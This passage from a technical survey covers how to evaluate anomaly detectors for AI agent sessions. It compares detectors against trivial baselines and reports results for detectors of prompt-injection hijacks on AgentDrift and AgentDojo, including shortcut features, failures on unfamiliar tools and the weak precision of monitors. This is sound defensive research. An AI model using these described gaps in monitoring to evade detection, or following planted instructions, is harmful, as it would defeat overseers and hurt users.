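| AUROC | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| VUS-PR | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A random detector run once rarely scores well under any of these measures, but a researcher who tries many random seeds and reports only the best can get a high AUROC by luck. Each series has only one anomalous segment, so a random detector's AUROC varies widely around 0.5. Its area under the precision–recall curve is usually near the prevalence, here about 0.3%, and is unlikely to rise much by chance. VUS-PR was more vulnerable to this selection on the Numenta data, where the best of 41 attempts succeeded on a quarter of the series.

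The six real detectors often ranked in a similar overall order under different measures, but on most series the top detector changed with the measure. A lead of one or two hundredths under a single measure is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better.

*Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that a wider margin raises even a random detector's VUS score. It corrects for this with a formula already common in the study of clustering:

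adjusted score = (V − E[V_random]) / (V_max − E[V_random])

V is the detector's score, E[V_random] is the average score of a random detector, and V_max is the best possible score. In the earlier example, where random flags had a point-adjusted F1 of 0.81, a detector with a point-adjusted F1 of 0.90 would get (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.47.

### Length as a detector of failed sessions

Agent researchers often label whole sessions, so they don't need point adjustment. But when each session is given the score of its most abnormal step, longer sessions tend to score higher even if nothing is wrong. If failed sessions are longer on average, even a detector that scores steps at random will seem to detect failure.

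In October 2026, Naagarajan and Streif measured how well run length alone detects failures on SILENT-Bench, their collection of τ-bench runs, where most failing agents stop early. They compared it with their distance measure for the agent's internal states. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Score | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
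| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Distance in internal states | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

On airline tasks, where agents work longer before they give up, counting steps detects failure almost as well as reading the model's internal states. On retail tasks, failed transcripts are slightly shorter than successful ones, so length doesn't help, and reading the internal states scores clearly higher. That advantage is uncertain, though, because only 18 of the 460 retail runs succeeded.

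Naagarajan and Streif also removed the part of each score that transcript length could predict. This lowered the AUROC of the internal distance from 0.787 to 0.679, so length explains part of its performance, but not all. In a different set of runs, its AUROC was only 0.624 on failures without any tool error.

Length also did well on arithmetic and financial questions, where the failures were wrong answers. It matched or beat the internal distance in three of seven tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, length had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for the internal distance.

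The simulated customer can distort a comparison too. In one pair of τ-bench datasets, the text embedding had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when an open model did. The internal distance's AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.781 to 0.810. Someone who tested only with GPT-4o would have ranked the text embedding first.

### Always naming the last step

Some monitors are also designed to locate the step where a session went wrong. SILENT-Bench defines the decisive step as the earliest action after which the correct actions can no longer reach the goal. Naagarajan and Streif find it by replaying a failed run and checking, after each step, whether the correct actions would still produce the right database.

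As noted earlier, only 66 of 596 failures had such a step. In the others, the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. A detector that always names the last step, without reading the run, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs dominated by these failures.

Naagarajan and Streif therefore measure how much a method adds to the best rule based on position:

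1. Score the rules "always first", "always middle" and "always last" on the labelled runs, along with a random guess, which is right with probability 1/n in a run of n steps.
2. Choose the best of the three position rules on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half. Repeat this over many random splits and take the average.
3. Subtract that accuracy from the method's own. The difference is the method's lift. Then test whether the lift could be due to chance.
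4. If the study compares several methods or datasets, correct the tests for the number of comparisons.

The next table applies this to several sets of runs. "Best method" means the top method in the main comparison, which includes GPT-4o as a judge. The accuracies for the position rules come from the full sets.

| Runs | Best position rule | Best method | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, airline | last, 0.88 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
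| Llama 8B, retail | last, 0.96 | 0.12 | −0.85 |
| Llama 70B, airline | last, 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Qwen 7B, airline | last, 0.15 | 0.32 | +0.17 |
| Who&When, generated systems | first, 0.16 | 0.30 | +0.14 |

The two positive lifts were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When Naagarajan and Streif used only failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best position rule was right 44% of the time and random guessing was right 43% of the time. The last-step rule had succeeded because of how the researchers labelled early stops.

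A method with negative lift can still be useful. Suppose that eight of ten failed support sessions end in a needless hand-off, which is labelled as the error, and the other two contain a harmful action in the middle. "Always last" is right in eight sessions. A method that finds both harmful actions and four of the hand-offs is right in six, so its lift over "always last" is −0.2, but it finds the two harmful actions that "always last" misses.

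Methods can also lose because they define the decisive step differently from the labels. An open model acting as judge was right on 41% of the Llama 8B airline failures. When the prompt explained that an early stop is labelled at the point of giving up, the judge's accuracy rose to 85%, still just below that of the last-step rule.

Some methods do beat trivial rules. On Who&When, the best published system was right 52% of the time, compared with 16% for always naming the first step. But the choice of trivial rule matters here too. Always naming the second step was right 26% of the time, slightly more than the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

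### Trivial rules to include

The right trivial rule depends on what the detectors score. The table also includes rules that were informative in the experiments on vehicles, escape rooms and live alarms.

| Task | Trivial rules |
|---|---|
| Find abnormal time steps in a sensor log | random scores, size of the input, change since the previous value, an untrained copy of the network |
| Find abnormal vehicle movements | constant velocity, straight-line interpolation |
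| Find failed sessions or altered plans | number of steps, length of the text, flagging everything if the metric is F1 |
| Find wrong actions of several types | average failure rate of each type |
| Raise an alarm during a session | an alarm after a fixed number of steps or tokens |
| Name the step that caused a failure | first, middle, last, the best fixed position, a random step |

Researchers should choose thresholds for these rules as they do for the detectors, and report results separately for each domain. Length needs particular care because failed sessions may be longer in one domain and shorter in another. Without labelled failures, they can score each session by how far its length is from that of a typical normal session.

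A trivial rule may catch every anomaly of one kind and miss the others. In the support agent's data, counting steps finds every loop but misses the wrong-order session and the misdirected reply, which are as short as normal sessions. A test set of mostly loops therefore could not show whether a sequence model is worth using. None of these rules uses the content of a session, so comparing a detector with them also can't show whether it has merely learned to recognise the task.

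## Rare hijacks, unfamiliar tools and repeated tasks

A detector can score well on a benchmark without recognising abnormal behaviour if the test sessions share tasks, tools or wording with the training sessions. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues measured how these overlaps and rare attacks affect detectors of hijacked agents. NIST, the US standards agency, counts an agent as hijacked if it comes across planted instructions during a legitimate task and then completes the attacker's task.

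All the detectors trained for the study learned from labelled attacks, so the study tests evaluation practice and can't rank the one-class SVM, the isolation forest and the LSTM autoencoder.

Abbasi and colleagues first audited eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces, including those of Trajectory Guard, TraceAegis and Zavrak's detector. In test sets that contained normal samples as well as attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the eleven evaluations varied this share, and six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed better evaluations.

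### Two benchmarks and five trained detectors

For training, they mainly used AgentDrift. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, describe how a Llama 3.3 model wrote all 12,536 sessions, for agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. The sessions are of four kinds:

- 4,000 ordinary harmless sessions
- 5,536 hijacked sessions
- 1,500 failed attacks, in which the agent reads the planted instructions and refuses them
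- 1,500 hard negatives, which are harmless but resemble attacks

In one hard negative, a user asks the agent to summarise an email thread and send the summary to two colleagues. One email in the thread contains a request to forward a document to the company's audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a supplier. Every recipient works at the company and every action serves the user's request, although the content resembles an attack. When the same Llama model reviewed the finished sessions, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mainly because of their suspicious content.

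The second benchmark, AgentDojo, supplied real runs of five language models in simulated workspace, travel, banking and Slack environments. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones.

They trained five detectors:

- The behavioural model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate the odds of an attack. It uses the ten features described earlier that don't identify individual tools.
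- The combined model adds a count for each tool.
- The sequence model is a GRU that reads the tool names in order and also receives the ten features.
- The step-embedding model is a small transformer that reads an embedding of each step's text.
- The word model is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the full text, including the planted instructions.

### Precision at a 2% attack rate

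The combined model had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. At a threshold that caught 80% of the hijacked training sessions, it caught 77.1% of those in the test set and flagged 19.2% of the harmless ones. If 2% of sessions are hijacked, the precision formula gives

precision = (0.02 × 0.771) / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.0154 / 0.2036 = 0.076

Out of 1,000 sessions, an analyst would receive about 15 true alerts and 188 false ones. On the test set, where half the sessions are hijacked, about 80% of the same detector's alerts are correct.

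Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the agent has. In the next table, only these sessions vary, while the threshold, recall and 2% attack rate stay the same.

| Harmless sessions | False-positive rate | False alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.118 | 116 | 0.117 |
| Test set mix, 27% hard negatives | 0.192 | 188 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 379 | 0.039 |

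Hard negatives alone can therefore change precision threefold. The combined model flagged them often even though its training data included hard negatives labelled as harmless. An email agent at a bank, where requests about audits and transfers are routine, might trigger false alerts far more often than the test set did.

The sequence model did better, with an AUROC of 0.936. Its precision at the same attack rate was 0.238, so about three quarters of its alerts would still be false. The word model had an AUROC of 0.999 and raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. That result depends heavily on how the language model wrote the data, as explained below.

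### Tools missing from the training data

Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage, κ, as

κ = Σ_τ Σₜ 1[aₜ ∈ V] / Σ_τ m(τ)

The sums run over the test sessions τ and their steps t. V is the set of tools used in the harmless training sessions, m(τ) is the number of calls in session τ, and 1[aₜ ∈ V] equals 1 if the tool at step t is in V and 0 otherwise.

They hid a random share of AgentDrift's 103 tool names in the test sessions to lower coverage without changing anything else. The table compares the results when all tools are known and when none are.

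| Detector | AUROC: all → none | False-positive rate: all → none |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 → 0.830 | 0.284 → 0.284 |
| Combined | 0.879 → 0.787 | 0.192 → 0.657 |
| Sequence | 0.936 → 0.674 | 0.045 → 0.737 |

The sequence model is the best of the three and the behavioural model the worst when all tools are known, but the order reverses when none are. The ranking changes between coverages of 0.775 and 0.483. At 0.483, the combined model's AUROC is 0.825, about the same as the behavioural model's 0.830, and the sequence model no longer outperforms the combined model.

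The reversal comes mainly from inputs that the models never received in training. If a session contains only unknown tools, all its tool counts are zero, and the combined model's score becomes

g = w_B·z_B + (w_A·c + b)

Here z_B holds the behavioural features, w_B and w_A are the weights for behaviour and tools, c holds the rescaled zero counts, and b is a constant. The bracketed terms are the same for every such session. In the experiments, w_A·c was between 1.65 and 1.90, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven, so recall and false alarms both rise.

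A constant can't change the ranking, so the ranking depends only on the behavioural weights. But training fitted those weights to work alongside the tool counts, so on their own they rank sessions less well than the weights of the behavioural model, which was trained without the counts.

The sequence model represents every unknown tool with the same special code. No training session contained this code, so the model never learned useful values for it. When Abbasi and colleagues left a whole domain out of training, the code raised the scores of harmless sessions from that domain by an average of 6.5 on the same log-odds scale.

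They largely fixed this with dropout, which hides some inputs at random during training. For the sequence model, they replaced one tool name in five with the unknown code. With no tools known, its AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 0.05 and 0.07 at every level of coverage. With all tools known, dropout did not lower the AUROC, which was 0.943.

Dropout can't replace the information in the missing names. In the left-out domains, the combined model with dropout ranked sessions almost exactly as the behavioural model did. It avoided most of the harm but gained nothing from its tool counts.

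AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. In tests that left out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the combined model didn't consistently do worse than the behavioural one. The crossing near 50% is therefore a reason to test detectors on new tools, but other agents may have a different crossing point or none.

### Why thresholds still fail

A new tool doesn't give the step-embedding model an untrained input, because the tool's name is text like any other. In the left-out domains the model's AUROC stayed between 0.904 and 0.959, but its threshold no longer worked. The false-positive rate rose from 0.001 to 0.049 for coding and 0.106 for web browsing. In banking, recall fell to 0.345.

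This can happen because a new domain may shift all the scores up or down, which leaves the ranking intact but moves many sessions across a fixed threshold. At a 2% attack rate, the model's precision would be above 0.9 on the original test set, but at most 0.16 on web browsing even with perfect recall.

An operator could reset the threshold on unlabelled sessions from the new domain so that the detector raises as many alerts as before. This controls the number of alerts but can't correct a poor ranking of sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues tried it with 200 sessions, the combined model still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, the sequence model's recall fell to between 0.12 and 0.27.

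### From AgentDrift to AgentDojo

Abbasi and colleagues then tested the AgentDrift detectors on AgentDojo, where only 7.5% of tool calls used a tool from the training data. As a control, they trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo and tested them there on different user tasks. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Detector | AgentDrift → AgentDrift | AgentDrift → AgentDojo | AgentDojo → AgentDojo |
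|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The combined model flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. The control shows that the hijacks were detectable, although the behavioural features were fairly weak even there. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a hijack, so it is unclear which difference caused the failure.

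AlignmentCheck, a language-model monitor that wasn't trained on either benchmark, did much better. It uses a prompt released by Meta that instructs a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The monitor receives tool names and arguments but not the tools' results, which contain the attacker's instructions. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

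Most of its alerts could still be false. With Llama 3.3 and the monitor's own decision rule, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones, which gives a precision of 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 3.8% of harmless runs, and precision rose to 0.320 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.59). On AgentDrift, however, the Claude version's precision was 0.054 because it flagged 31% of harmless sessions.

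The AgentDojo results may be somewhat optimistic, since Meta had also evaluated the prompt on that benchmark. Even so, the results suggest that the trained detectors failed because of what they learned from AgentDrift.

### Wording that gives the answer away

Both benchmarks contain surface shortcuts, which are clues that separate the classes in one dataset but have little to do with hijacking. In AgentDrift's training data, the string "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions but 5% of hijacked ones. Removing all digits hardly changed the word model's AUROC, so similar clues must be spread over many other words.

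In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the planted instructions occur in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no harmless run. A rule that searches for them has an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also occur in 94.7% of unsuccessful attacks, so the rule detects attempted attacks rather than successful ones.

The behavioural model also takes a shortcut by relying mostly on the average length of the tools' results, which is shorter in AgentDrift's hijacked sessions but slightly longer in AgentDojo's. Attackers can influence some of these cues because they write part of the text that the agent reads.

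Pinjari and Saint-Germain found another shortcut in their own data, where a session's user often predicts its label. Each session has a fictional user with a company and contacts. Separate computing jobs created the different kinds of session, often with their own sets of users, so in four of the five domains most users appear in only one kind. A lookup table that finds the same user in the training data and copies that user's most common label is right 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always answering "not hijacked". When Abbasi and colleagues put no user in both the training and test sets, their detectors showed no clear loss in performance, so the detectors probably weren't relying on this shortcut.

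Shortcuts also make it hard to interpret *DriftNet* (2026), a transformer detector with an F1 of 0.983 on AgentDrift. On a test set with no tasks from training, it flagged only 6 of 204 hard negatives and none of the 218 failed attacks. Its error counts imply a precision of about 0.58 at a 2% attack rate, far better than the combined model's. But the step-embedding model in the transfer test, which copies DriftNet's design and has an F1 of 0.973 on the same split, did no better than chance on AgentDojo. Someone would have to run the original DriftNet on AgentDojo to find out whether it does better.

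*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a smaller gap for detectors of malicious prompts. The detectors used a language model's internal activations and were trained on 18 datasets. Leaving a whole dataset out of training lowered the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points compared with ordinary cross-validation. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a detector could classify those prompts correctly by identifying which dataset they came from.

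### Repeated tasks

Detectors can also use the task as a shortcut. In May 2026, Zavrak compared a random split of RAS-Eval sessions with a task-disjoint split, using the same neural network on both. The table gives the AUROC for each split.

| Input | Random split | Task-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|
| Tool metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Content embeddings | 0.992 | 0.891 |

RAS-Eval has 80 tasks, and different tasks use different tools. Suppose nearly all attacked sessions in the support company's data came from refund requests. A classifier could then do well on a random split by flagging every session that uses the refund tool, but that rule would be useless on tasks the classifier hadn't trained on.

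The same change made little difference on AgentDrift. A logistic regression on tool counts alone had an AUROC of 0.777 on the standard split and 0.788 on unseen tasks. All tasks within an AgentDrift domain share the same tools, so tool coverage is 100% on both splits. Keeping training and test tasks separate is therefore not enough to test a detector on unfamiliar tools.

Adding content embeddings improved Zavrak's results far more than changing the network did. The gain described earlier, from 0.640 to 0.917, was measured on task-disjoint splits, so repeated tasks can't explain it. XGBoost scored higher, at 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.071. If 2% of cases were attacks, its precision would be about 0.21.

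The attacks that XGBoost detected may have been unusually obvious, since few of them altered only the arguments of a tool call. The neural network's recall on that type of attack was just 0.368. On ATBench, which has shorter sessions and subtler attacks, XGBoost's AUROC was 0.758 and the best classifier's was 0.784.

The content embeddings may also have revealed which language model ran each session. All of the attacked RAS-Eval sessions came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight. Zavrak couldn't identify that one model from metadata, but he couldn't rule out that its writing style made it identifiable.

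### Lessons for detectors trained only on normal sessions

The precision arithmetic applies to any detector, but hard negatives may cause even more trouble for the three baselines, which have no labelled attacks from which to learn how an unusual but harmless session differs from an attack. In a manual check of 50 false alarms from *LogNEO* (2026), a detector trained on normal software logs, 62% were rare but valid operations, such as emergency data recovery. *AnomalyGen* (2026) addresses this weakness by using a program's code to add valid sequences that the training logs lack.

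Unfamiliar tools can also make the baselines fail, though in different ways. If the support company replaces search, read and reply with three new tools, every session becomes (0, 0, 0) in the old count format, including loops. Neither baseline can then distinguish a loop from an ordinary session. The one-class SVM from the earlier example, with γ = 0.5, gives every session a score of 0.67 and raises an alert on each. The isolation forest trained on normal sessions gives them all 0.48, the same as the most common normal session, and raises no alerts.

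Tests on software logs gave a similar result for the isolation forest. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) compared four unsupervised detectors on seven datasets. On logs from a supercomputer called Liberty, with anomalies removed from the training data, the forest did poorly, while a simple count of terms absent from the training data had a nearly perfect AUROC. The researchers suspect that the forest can't handle such terms.

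DeepLog, the LSTM that predicts the next log entry, has the opposite problem because it treats every new type of entry as an anomaly. In older experiments on another supercomputer's logs, *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) reports an F1 of 0.927 when the data were split randomly into training and test sets. When all the test data came later than the training data, F1 fell to 0.426 and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 56%.

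Nyyssölä and colleagues, however, found that random and chronological splits gave nearly the same average AUROC for their unsupervised detectors, at 0.617 and 0.625. The two results are compatible, because new entries can push harmless cases over DeepLog's threshold while barely changing how a simpler detector ranks cases. Neither result shows how an LSTM autoencoder would respond to new tools in an agent's traces. Dropout on tool names might help it, but Abbasi and colleagues tested dropout only on detectors trained with labelled attacks.

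A detector trained only on normal data can't learn that a particular task tends to involve attacks, so the inflation that Zavrak measured doesn't carry over directly. The detector may instead flag a task simply because it is new. A random split would hide these false alarms, so a task-disjoint split is still useful for measuring them.

Drawing harmless sessions and anomalies from different sources, as the Skynet experiments did, can also inflate normal-only results. Zhang and colleagues caught every anomaly in two of three collections, at a false-positive rate of 0.89%, but some of that success may come from recognising the source. On the third collection, recall was lower for planted instructions, the type of attack in AgentDrift and AgentDojo, because those sessions looked more like normal ones.

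One practical advantage of normal-only detectors is that when an agent's tools change, an operator can refit them on normal local sessions without collecting new attacks. Dubey did the same for a new language model. To measure how well this works, a researcher could fit the three baselines on harmless AgentDrift sessions from four domains and test them on the fifth, then repeat the test after adding a few dozen harmless sessions from the fifth domain to the training data.
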